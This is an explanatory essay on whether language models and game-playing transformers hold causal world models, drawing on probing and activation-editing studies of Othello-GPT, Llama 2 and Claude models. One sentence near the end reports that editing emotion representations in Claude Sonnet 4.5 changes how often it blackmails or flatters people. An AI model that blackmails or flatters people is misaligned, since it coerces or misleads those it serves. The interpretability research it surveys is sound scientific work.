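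The swaps had an unfair advantage because they contained the correct information. But their success shows that corrections at that location can improve the simulators' predictions, so the poor results of the learned edits don't show that the location was irrelevant. In one game, a swap raised the accuracy of the predicted terrain from 72.2% to 96.4%. Eight steps later, accuracy was 70.0%, compared with 61.3% without the swap. The effect would not have lasted if the swap had changed only the immediate output and nothing the simulator carried forward.

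Swapping in activations from real inputs and editing activations to represent impossible states guard against opposite mistakes. When researchers wrote unreachable boards into Othello-GPT, the unnatural activations could easily have made its predictions worse, but they do not explain well why it predicted almost exactly the right legal moves for so many different boards.

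## World model or collection of rules of thumb

If the Othello edits are sound and Othello-GPT uses its internal board to predict moves, then it has a world model with a causal role by Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's definition. A sceptic can accept this and still think the term "world model" overstates what the network has learned. When we say that people have a good model of a game, we usually mean that they know a few general rules and can apply them to any position. Othello-GPT's board could instead come from many narrow rules, learned separately, that happen to agree on almost every position. Some evidence for this comes from inside the network, and some from experiments in which researchers retrained similar networks on new tasks.

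### The rules inside Othello-GPT

In 2024, a group of students in a training programme created by Neel Nanda tried to work out how Othello-GPT computes the board and how it gets from the board to the legal moves. They concluded that it had learned a "bag of heuristics". Melanie Mitchell's *LLMs and World Models, Part 2* (2025) describes one of their examples, a neuron that becomes active when a player has just played A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied. It pushes the representations of B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours", the label for discs that belong to the player who has just moved. This is correct if A4 has trapped the discs on B4 and C4 against a disc on D4. An earlier neuron blocks the rule if B4 doesn't come before A4 in the list of moves.

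The rule covers only these squares, and the network needs different neurons for the same pattern one row up. The rule is also sometimes wrong. For example, A4 might be legal only because it traps a disc on B5 against one on C6. If the opponent has discs on B4 and C4, and D4 is empty, no disc in that row changes colour, but the rule still tends to give B4 and C4 to the player who moved. Other rules then have to outweigh it. The students found that the network needed more layers to reach the right answer when the rule misfired, and that its representations of squares often strengthened and weakened several times before settling. We would expect both if the network were adding up many unreliable rules.

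The network seems to find legal moves by detecting patterns of discs. A move in the corner can trap between one and six discs along each of three lines, so 18 different patterns can make it legal. The whole board has about a thousand such patterns. The students found 610 neurons that detected the patterns for a single move almost perfectly, and those in three of the later layers covered about three quarters of all patterns. When they deleted one of these neurons before the last layer, the probability of its move fell by 1.5% on average, while other moves hardly changed. Other neurons mostly respond to how many moves the players have made, which helps because edges and corners are more likely to be legal late in the game.

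*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* uses decision trees to search for more of these rules. Each tree predicts a neuron's activity from the answers to at most four questions about the board. The students couldn't rule out that the network also has one compact algorithm, but their best guess was that it doesn't.

### An orrery or a set of epicycles

The first Othello results did not impress Mitchell, because a two-layer probe might have computed the board itself. The linear probes changed her mind, and she and her collaborators then tried to disprove the claims about them and failed. She accepts that the board has a causal role. But she thinks a world model should also be abstract and easy to use, like an orrery, which has only a few gears but lets people answer many questions about the planets. If the students are right, she says, Othello-GPT is more like Ptolemy's system,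 in which planets moved on small circles, or epicycles, carried around by larger ones. Such a system can predict well but be hard to adapt. She suggests, for example, that Othello-GPT could not easily switch to a ten-by-ten board.

Her explanation is that people have little working memory, think slowly and have limited energy, so they have to find abstract models. A large network can store an enormous number of specific rules, so it has less need to replace them with abstract models.

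Results on the ten-by-ten board are hard to interpret because Othello-GPT has no tokens for the extra squares and would fail even if it had learned the rules in their most general form. A fairer test would use unfamiliar positions on the ordinary board. Li and colleagues came close to this when they edited the network's activations to represent boards that legal play cannot reach. The network still predicted almost exactly the right moves, so the rules its later layers use, whatever they are, work on boards that could not have occurred in training.

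In Othello-GPT, even a compact method could look like a large collection of rules. A person updates the board one move at a time, but the network has too few layers for that and must do much of the work in parallel. An ordinary program might find legal moves with a short loop over squares and directions. If we built separate hardware for each pass of the loop and ran it all at once, the result would be about a thousand pattern detectors and no loop. The network's pattern neurons look much like this. The A4 rule is a better example for the sceptic, because it ignores the colours of the discs and so gives wrong answers that other rules must correct.

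The sceptic is still right about description length. One sentence can state the rule behind all the patterns, but the network has to learn and store separate detectors for them. Training produced a very accurate predictor that is much longer than the shortest program, which weakens the version of the compression argument in which accurate prediction and short programs go together.

But a collection of heuristics can produce a world model. Suppose one network has rules that go directly from lists of moves to legal moves, and another has rules that go from lists of moves to the contents of squares, then from squares to legal moves. Both are collections of rules, but in the second we can change one square and alter every prediction that depends on it. The edits are good evidence that Othello-GPT is of this second kind, and the students' findings support this, since the A4 rule works by updating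 squares. Defining a world model as a readable representation of the state doesn't require the network to compute that state elegantly.

### Learning a new task from a few examples

The sceptic's other evidence comes from Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025). *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* tests what networks learn when researchers train them a little further on a new task. The researchers call their test an inductive bias probe, where an inductive bias is a tendency to prefer some answers when the data allow several. The test doesn't read the network's activations. In Othello, it relies on the idea that someone who thinks in terms of boards should give the same answer for the same board, whatever order of moves produced it.

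1. Give every state a random label, 0 or 1.
2. Train the network further on a small set of inputs, each with the label of its state.
3. Record the network's answers for other inputs.
4. Repeat with new labels, starting each time from the original network.

Many of the other inputs lead to states whose labels the network has never received, so there is no correct answer for them. The test looks instead at which inputs get the same answer as each other. Its two measures are

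R-IB = P(same answer | same state), and

D-IB = 1 − P(same answer | different states).

R-IB is high if the network respects states, and D-IB is high if it distinguishes them. For example, the lamp is initially off and changes state at every press. Suppose there are four inputs and four rounds of training. The label for "off" is 0, 0, 1 and 1 in those rounds, and the label for "on" is 0, 1, 0 and 1.

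| Input | Lamp | Answers based on the lamp | Answers based on the last event | Same answer for every input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wait, wait | off | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 1, 1 |
| press, press | off | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1, 1 |
| press, wait | on | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 1, 1 |
| wait, press | on | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1, 1 |
| **R-IB** | | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
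| **D-IB** | | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |

In the first column of answers, inputs with the same state always agree. Inputs with different states agree by chance in half of the rounds, so an ideal learner has a D-IB of 0.5. A network that goes by the last event gives "wait, wait" and "press, wait" the same answer, although the lamp is off after one and on after the other. A network that gives every input the same answer respects states perfectly but never distinguishes them, so neither measure is enough alone. Vafa and colleagues rescale the scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

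### Planets without Newton

Vafa and colleagues first tried the idea on a transformer with 109 million weights, trained on the positions of planets in ten million simulated solar systems. Its predictions were extremely accurate, with an R² above 0.9999. Under Newton's laws, a solar system's state consists of the planets' masses, relative positions and relative velocities. When the researchers trained the network further on simple functions of this state, it often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for very similar ones.

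They also trained it to predict the force between a planet and its sun, which Newton's law gives as

F = Gm₁m₂/r².

The next test used symbolic regression, a search for a formula that fits a set of numbers, to find the law implied by the network's predictions. The search produced a different formula for each of five samples. One was proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't depend on the distance r. The same search recovered Newton's law every time from the predictions of a simple method that had access to the true state.

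It's easy to read too much into this striking failure. All five formulas came from the predictions of one retrained network, which is unlikely to contain five laws of gravity. More probably, its predictions follow no simple formula, and the search fitted each sample differently. The comparison is also uneven, because the successful method received the masses directly. A planet's mass hardly affects its own orbit, so the network couldn't have inferred it from the planet's positions. The researchers partly allowed for this by supplying two true force values from each test orbit, leaving only the distance to vary. They also tried pairs of bodies with similar masses, whose orbits reveal more about those masses, and again got a nonsensical law.

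The orbit network could also have a world model that isn't Newton's. The simulation left out the pull of planets on each other, so Kepler's laws are enough to predict every orbit in it, and they don't mention force. Since the researchers didn't probe or edit this network, we don't know which quantities it represents. Their result is good evidence that accurate prediction of orbits didn't prepare the network to learn about forces from a few examples. (Three language models, including OpenAI's o3, also mostly did badly when given ten force values for each orbit, but all three are now far behind the best models.)

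### Two sets of Othello results

For Othello, Vafa and colleagues trained five kinds of network on 20 million games, then ran 100 rounds of the test with 100 labelled examples in each. The table gives results for three of these kinds, along with their accuracy after training on a different task, judging which colour has more discs. "Untrained" networks started the new tasks with random weights. RNNs and Mamba carry a running memory from token to token.

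| Network | R-IB | D-IB | Which colour has more discs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, untrained | 0.71 | 0.84 | 75.4% |
| Transformer, trained on Othello | 0.70 | 0.62 | 95.6% |
| Mamba, untrained | 0.30 | 0.93 | 81.6% |
| Mamba, trained on Othello | 0.68 | 0.73 | 93.7% |
| RNN, untrained | 0.23 | 0.99 | 75.5% |
| RNN, trained on Othello | 0.63 | 0.80 | 79.2% |

The trained transformer almost always predicted legal moves, but it scored no better on the test than a transformer that had not been trained on the game. Vafa and colleagues suggest that the networks instead group boards by their legal next moves. Their example is a walker on a line of five positions. The walker can't go left from the first position or right from the last, but all moves are legal from the middle three, so training on legal moves does less to make a network distinguish them.

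To test this on Othello, they calculated D-IB separately for pairs of different boards with the same legal moves and pairs with different legal moves. The transformer scored 0.46 on the first and 0.63 on the second, and all five networks showed the same pattern. Mamba networks trained to write out the board often got some squares wrong but still produced a board with the right legal moves. This fits the idea that the networks recover only as much of the board as they need. But boards with the same legal moves may also be more alike in other ways, and a score of 0.46 means the transformer still distinguished many of them.

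The earlier tests by Vafa and colleagues, developed for automata such as street maps, give a very different impression. In 2024 they applied these tests to the two networks Li and colleagues had trained. They also replaced some of the networks' moves with random legal ones, as with the taxi detours.

| | Random games | Championship games |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence compression | 0.98 | 0.00 |
| Distinction precision | 0.99 | 0.65 |
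| Distinction recall | 1.00 | 0.27 |
| Valid games, no detours | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Valid games, 1% detours | 0.99 | 0.66 |
| Valid games, 10% detours | 0.97 | 0.05 |
| Valid games, 50% detours | 0.99 | 0.01 |

The network trained on random games almost passes as a perfect model of Othello, while the one trained on championship games fails as soon as games become unusual. This agrees with the results of the edits, which worked very well on the random-game network and poorly on one trained on human games. So behavioural tests and edits don't generally conflict, although the edits do disagree with the 2025 test.

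An edit leaves the weights unchanged and shows what the network uses to predict moves, whereas the 2025 test changes the weights and shows what the network learns easily from 100 examples. A defender of the Othello results can argue that a network may represent the board but use other information to learn a new task, because its activations also contain the latest move and other facts about the order of play, and the labels don't specify which information to use.

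The new task is also odd for a network that represents the board square by square. With random labels, two boards that differ by one disc are as likely to have different labels as two boards with little in common. A network that represents each square separately will tend to give similar boards the same answer, which lowers its D-IB. The test inputs made this more likely, since they all came from the first ten moves of openings that led to the same board.

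This reply doesn't explain the R-IB scores. If the network relies on the board, it should give the same answer for two lists of moves that produce the same board, however it treats similar boards. A score of 0.70 shows that the transformer didn't consistently rely on the board in the new task.

Training on Othello helped every network on tasks that depend more naturally on the board. The transformer's accuracy at judging which colour had more discs rose from 75.4% to 95.6%, although its scores on the 2025 test had not improved. Vafa and colleagues report that networks with better scores transfer better, but they give the correlations without their signs. When we recalculate the correlations from the published scores for all ten networks, we get the same sizes but negative signs, so networks with better scores tended to be less accurate. For Othello, the test is therefore weak evidence about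 whether a network can use its knowledge of the board on new tasks.

### Tracking a state and understanding a game

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) distinguishes three kinds of understanding. A network has conceptual understanding if it connects different descriptions of the same thing, as when one internal feature responds both to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to pictures of it. It has state-of-the-world understanding if it connects such features into facts. Principled understanding requires a compact procedure that covers many facts.

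They credit Othello-GPT with state-of-the-world understanding, which they call dynamic because the represented board changes during the game. Besides the probes and edits, they cite how the network arranges its squares. When they reduced the probe directions for the squares to two dimensions, neighbouring squares ended up next to each other, much as on a real board. They are careful about this result. Li and colleagues had found a weaker version of the pattern even in probes trained on random weighted sums of the moves instead of the network's activations, and nobody has shown that the network uses the pattern.

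Their example of principled understanding is a small transformer that learned to add numbers modulo 113, where 55 + 71 is 13 instead of 126. At first it memorised the training examples and failed on new ones. After about 10,000 passes through the data, it became almost perfect on new sums. Researchers found that it turned each number into a rotation around a circle and added the rotations, so sums above 112 wrapped around. It learned this method only when training also penalised large weights, which favours simpler solutions.

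Nobody has found a comparable procedure in Othello-GPT for working out which discs a move flips. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) treats the network as having learned an internal model of the rules as well as the board, but the edits support the claim about the board much more directly.

Beckmann and Queloz don't think that heuristics rule out understanding, because people rely on them too. They describe language models as a "motley mix" of mechanisms that work in parallel, some general and others very shallow. They worry about whether we can trust such a mix. People can notice that a rule of thumb has failed and look for a simpler principle that explains more, but we can't tell from a network's success which of its mechanisms was responsible. A bad mechanism can also override a good one. For example, researchers found that a language model had a circuit for judging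 whether a syllogism is valid, but an implausible premise could activate other mechanisms that overrode it.

A more basic objection is that even a perfect record of states may leave out the explanation that matters. In *Beyond World Models*, Gupta and Pruthi borrow an example from Douglas Hofstadter, a computer made of falling dominoes that tests whether a number is prime. If we enter 641, one domino never falls. Someone who tracks every domino can say that none of its neighbours fell, and neither did theirs. But the real explanation is that 641 is prime, and no domino represents that.

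Their other examples make the same point about proofs and theories. We can check every step of a proof without seeing why its author took those steps. We can picture electrons jumping between orbits in Niels Bohr's model of the atom without knowing that he proposed the jumps to explain why atoms emit light only at certain frequencies. Similarly, good Othello players want corners largely because a disc there can never change colour, but a network could track every disc perfectly without representing that reason.

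One obvious reply is to count "641 is prime" as part of the state. Gupta and Pruthi answer that if we can add any abstraction, no failure could count against the claim that understanding consists in having a world model. This is a fair objection to that general claim, but it has less force against claims about a particular network. If we say in advance that a network represents whether the number is prime, we can look for that representation with a simple probe and edit it, and the results could show that we were wrong. Gupta and Pruthi argue that understanding doesn't consist in having a world model, but they don't deny that AI systems can understand things.

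Wu (2026), in *Map Users and Mapmakers*, grants that a network's representation is meaningful and that the network uses it, then asks what this tells us about the network's ability to learn. Two systems could have the same map of six places and the same method for finding routes, so that both can find routes nobody has asked about before. Suppose both are then told which of the 15 possible connections exist in a different network of passages between the same places. One system draws a new map, while the other keeps using the old one. No number of questions about the first map could have revealed this difference.

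Learning a new map from a description is also different from learning it from examples. A system might be able to apply any rule we state but unable to work out the same rule from examples, even when only one rule fits them.

Wu applies this to the AI researcher Andrew Ng's claim that the Othello work is a compelling demonstration that language models build world models. Wu agrees that the edits support the claim if it means that the network represents the board and uses that representation to predict moves. But the edits don't show that the trained network could learn the rules of another game. Training produced the board representation, but it is no longer running when the trained network predicts moves.

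The 2025 test retrains the network, so it measures how well the network and the training method together learn something new. A network could therefore score poorly even if it uses its board representation very well. Successful edits to that representation also don't show how the network would cope with a new game. To test this, we could give a trained network several complete games played under an unfamiliar rule, leave its weights unchanged, and check whether its predictions in the next game start to follow that rule.

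## Whether the evidence carries over to large language models

In the Othello experiments, researchers knew the state of the board after every move and the complete rules for which moves were legal, so they could calculate what a network should predict after an edit. For a sentence such as "The train from Dallas was late, so Maria", nobody can list the facts that determine the next word, and we have no rule for turning those facts into probabilities. If we edited a model to represent Dallas as a city in California, we couldn't calculate how its predictions for the next word should change.

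Some sentences are easier to study because the right ending depends mainly on one fact. For "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", that fact is that Dallas is in Texas. If Dallas were in California, the right ending would be Sacramento instead of Austin. Much of the research on large language models uses sentences like this, which let researchers test one fact at a time but not a whole world state.

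### A map of the world in Llama 2

*Language Models Represent Space and Time* (Gurnee and Tegmark, 2023), an influential early study, gave Llama 2 models the names of 39,585 places and trained linear probes to predict latitude and longitude from the activations at the last token of each name. Other probes predicted when 37,539 historical figures died. For the 70-billion-parameter model, R² on held-out names was 0.91 for places around the world, 0.84 for years of death and 0.36 for places in New York City. Two-layer probes did little better than linear ones.

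Gurnee and Tegmark noticed that a model might record only which country a place is in. The probe could then learn each country's coordinates from its training data, and the map would come from the probe. To test this, they left one country at a time out of that data. For each place, they measured the share of other places that the probe put closer to that place's true location than it put the place itself. This share rose from 7% to 16% for the missing countries, while guessing would give 50%. The probe tended to put a missing country in the right direction but at the wrong position, which they consider weak evidence that the model represents the geometry.

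Gurnee and Tegmark's edits were much more limited. In the smallest Llama 2 model, they found a neuron whose weights resembled the direction of a time probe. They fixed its activation at different values while the model completed sentences saying that a work "was written in 19…", and the predicted decade changed for the song, the film and the book they tried. They also switched off individual neurons and found that the model's predictions worsened most in related contexts, such as descriptions of a town's climate. These edits suggest that the neurons matter, but Gurnee and Tegmark didn't move a city on the represented map and check whether the model's other answers about it changed to match.

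### How much of the map is already in the words

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg use this study as an example of a world model that may not be "learned" in their sense, because counts of which words occur together already contain a rough map. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, explain how. Let Pᵢⱼ be the probability that words i and j occur near each other, and Pᵢ and Pⱼ their separate frequencies. Older models that give each word one fixed vector approximately learn the main patterns in

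log(Pᵢⱼ / PᵢPⱼ),

which is positive if two words occur together more often than chance would predict. Karkada and colleagues prove that if this quantity depends only on the distance between two places or dates, the vectors form waves across the map or calendar. For months, the longest waves put month number i at a point proportional to

(cos 30i°, sin 30i°),

so the twelve months form a circle in the right order. Adding shorter waves allows a linear probe to recover dates or coordinates more precisely. Karkada and colleagues found similar shapes inside large language models. With fixed word vectors, the circle survived even when they removed all the counts of months occurring with other months. Words such as "ski" and "beach" also depend on the season, and their counts were enough to put the months in order.

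Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, measured how well baselines built on such associations perform on Gurnee and Tegmark's data. One baseline averages fixed vectors for the words in a name. A stronger one uses a fixed vector for each Wikipedia article, built from the words around links to that article, so two places with the same name have different vectors. The table gives results for names that have an article vector.

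| Source of the prediction | R² for latitude | Median error in location | R² for year of death | Median error in year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of word vectors | 0.48 | 3,480 km | 0.54 | 175 years |
| Wikipedia article vectors | 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 | 109 years |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion weights | 0.77 | 1,192 km | 0.74 | 124 years |
| Llama 2, 7 billion weights | 0.89 | 758 km | 0.82 | 84 years |

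Llama 2 is the most precise, but guessing the average location for each place's country would give an R² of about 0.96 for latitude. Within countries, Llama 2's predicted latitudes correlated only weakly with the true ones, at about 0.35. When Barenholtz left whole continents out of the probes' training data, the probes did worse than guessing the average location, whichever vectors or activations they used. Leaving out one country is an easier test, because its neighbours are still in the training data.

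The world map still seems to pass the test for being learned. *How High Is 0.6?* reports that counts of short letter sequences in the names give an R² of 0.61, well below the results for Llama 2. For New York City, the same counts give 0.33, and the largest model's 0.36 is within the margin of error, so the New York map might come entirely from borough names and numbers in the text. Llama 2 must do some computation to get from the tokens of a name to a location, but much of it may consist of identifying the place and recalling its country, which requires much less than a map.

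These results support one of Sutskever's premises, that text contains facts about the world and a network can pick them up by learning to predict the text. They also show that a readable map is weak evidence for anything more elaborate than stored associations. As Barenholtz points out, they can't show whether a model uses the map, because testing that requires editing the map.

### Replacing Texas with California

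Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, edited an intermediate fact in Claude 3.5 Haiku, then one of Anthropic's commercial models. The model correctly completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might first infer that the state is Texas, or it might have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin.

The researchers trained a simpler substitute for part of the model. This substitute has 30 million features, which often have a recognisable meaning. They used it to trace a possible route from "Dallas" to "Texas" to "Austin", then tested this route in the real model. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated California features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". Suppressing the Dallas features produced other state capitals, and suppressing the "capital" features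 produced answers that weren't capitals.

Like changing the disc on C4, the swap had a specific result that the researchers could predict, which is good evidence that the model used a representation of the U.S. state to answer this question. Some Dallas features also promoted "Austin" directly, without going through Texas. Lindsey and colleagues found such parallel mechanisms for almost every prompt they examined.

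They say their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they present their successes as case studies, so we don't know how often such a swap would work on a random sample of questions. The swap also changed the answer to only one kind of question, so, as with the edits to facts about the Eiffel Tower, it may not have changed the model's representation of where the city is.

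### Success and failure in 2026

More recent experiments report some success rates, though mostly for models much smaller than the best available. Many use two-hop questions, which require an intermediate fact called the bridge (Texas, in the Dallas example).

*When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?* (2026) studies chains of ten such steps in a network that passes its activations through the same layers repeatedly. It reports that replacing the representation of an intermediate entity (a person or thing) redirected later steps and the final answer. As a control, the researchers took replacement activations from chains that had reached the same entity by a different relation. In the main version of this test, the model kept its original answer in 99.6% to 99.9% of cases. The edited activations therefore seem to represent the entity itself, regardless of how the model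 arrived at it.

Edits worked much less well in an ordinary language model, Qwen2.5-7B. *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (2026) tested the model on questions such as where a book's author died. For 78% of books, the author was among the ten tokens that the model's activations most favoured near the end of "… was written by". In "The person who wrote … died in", this was true for at most 0.1% of books at the bridge, where the sentence refers to the author without naming them. Inserting the model's own representation of the author there raised accuracy only from 27% to 39%, which on balance fixed about one in six wrong answers. The model could name the author when asked, but it usually couldn't use the same fact as a step towards another answer.

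Training can reduce this gap. At different points in training, *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) swapped the bridge entity's representations between contexts. The swaps began to succeed as the model became able to answer the corresponding two-hop questions, first for familiar facts and later for less familiar ones. This suggests that a model gradually learns to represent an entity the same way whether it is an answer or an intermediate step.

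Other experiments change how strongly a model relies on the bridge, without replacing it. *Bridge Routing Heads* (2026) identifies attention heads that carry the bridge in multilingual models. Removing the effect of these heads made correct answers less likely, and amplifying some of these heads corrected some mistakes. As with the chess players' skill, the prediction is only whether performance will improve or worsen.

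The same is true of an experiment on a much stronger model. Barenholtz discusses work by Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), who found that editing representations of emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5 changes how often it blackmails or flatters people. Barenholtz could recognise emotions from fixed word vectors in similar stories that avoided naming them, so the edits are the more important evidence. But we have no rule for predicting exactly how much blackmail a given level of desperation should produce.

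Beckmann and Queloz describe an edit to Claude 3 Sonnet in which researchers fixed a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge at ten times its normal maximum. When asked about its physical form, the model answered, "I am the Golden Gate Bridge." The feature clearly affects what the model writes about, but the edit doesn't test whether the model has correct beliefs about the bridge.

### World models that work only in some contexts

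Li, Viégas and Wattenberg call a world model "local" if it satisfies their definition only for some states of the world. If W′ is this set, the condition becomes

g(f₁(α(w))) = φ(w) for every w in W′.

A local world model can also be causal if it affects the output in the predicted way for states in W′. One example is the representation of what the beakers contain. Nobody has shown that this representation affects the output when the text is about something else.

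The idea helps to explain why edits to language models give such mixed results. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, Lindsey and colleagues found features for words that the model planned to use at the end of a poem's next line. Suppressing the "rabbit" feature could make the model end the line with "habit" instead. But changing these features had an effect only at the line break before the new line. Qwen2.5-7B could retrieve a book's author when it had to name the author, but often couldn't when it had to use that fact in a longer question. A test in the wrong place could therefore miss a useful representation, and a successful test in one place wouldn't show that the model uses the representation elsewhere.

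A claim about a local world model can become trivial if W′ is too small. If replacing Texas with California works only for questions about capitals in one particular wording, the model may just have a rule for such sentences. If the replacement also changes answers about time zones, neighbouring states and the largest city, in many wordings, it is much more reasonable to say that the model represents which state Dallas is in. The claim should therefore specify the range of questions it covers, and researchers should test questions throughout that range.

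### What new mathematics shows

The argument from performance is much stronger now than when Sutskever made it in 2023. By late 2026, language models had proved long-open conjectures in mathematics. They can't have memorised these proofs, because the proofs didn't exist when the models were trained. Knowing which words usually follow each other in mathematical writing isn't enough, since a proof can sound right and still fail because of one bad step.

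A system that finds a long proof has to keep track of what it has assumed and what it still has to prove, and apply general methods to cases nobody has worked out before. Success at this is good evidence against the claim that language models only repeat or recombine familiar text. It also makes the simplest version of the third view, that a model has only shallow rules for familiar cases, very hard to believe for mathematics.

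But we can't work out from a proof how the system represents any of this. Some of the state may be in the text, because a model that writes down its assumptions and intermediate results can read them again later. The model and text together would then keep track of the whole proof, while the model's activations might represent only the part needed for the next step. If a system makes many attempts and uses a program to reject invalid ones, some of its reliability comes from that program. And a model that combines general mechanisms with shallow ones might understand algebra very well but still rely on loose associations when it answers questions about Dallas.

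### What a convincing experiment would need

A better test of the Dallas example would use one edit to answer many questions.

| Question about the state containing Dallas | Normal answer | Answer after changing Texas to California |
|---|---|---|
| What is its capital? | Austin | Sacramento |
| What is its largest city? | Houston | Los Angeles |
| Which state borders it to the north? | Oklahoma | Oregon |
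| Which country is it in? | United States | United States |

Researchers should find the edit using one kind of question and test it on the others, so that it can't succeed just by supplying one answer. They should also check the intermediate fact separately. *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026) does something similar by scoring a model's preference for the correct intermediate fact and for the correct final answer. If an edit makes the model represent California but the answer is still "Austin", the model may have used the shortcut. If the answer changes but the model still represents the original state, the edit may have written the answer directly.

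The experiment also needs controls. Substituting activations that represent Texas but come from a prompt about Houston should not change the answers, just as replacements for the same entity did not change them in the looped transformer. Edits of the same size at other positions in the text should rarely produce the predicted answers. The researchers should sample the questions at random from a range chosen in advance and count every failure in the success rate.

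*Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026) gives models invented facts about things with made-up names and asks them to combine several in writing. Researchers can calculate what the answer should become if one fact changes, and the model can't have learned that answer from other text. The paper also distinguishes edits that produce this answer from edits that only disrupt the original one. When ordinary text has no calculable answer, researchers could compare the edited model with an unedited one whose prompt says that Dallas is in California.

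For the strongest models, formal mathematics may be the best place to try this. A proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a proof, keeps an exact list of the current assumptions and of what remains to be proved. Researchers could edit a model's activations so that they represent a number as odd instead of even, then use the proof assistant to check whether the model's next step is valid under the new assumption. The text would still contain the original assumption, so the edit would probably have to be repeated at several layers, as in the Othello experiments.
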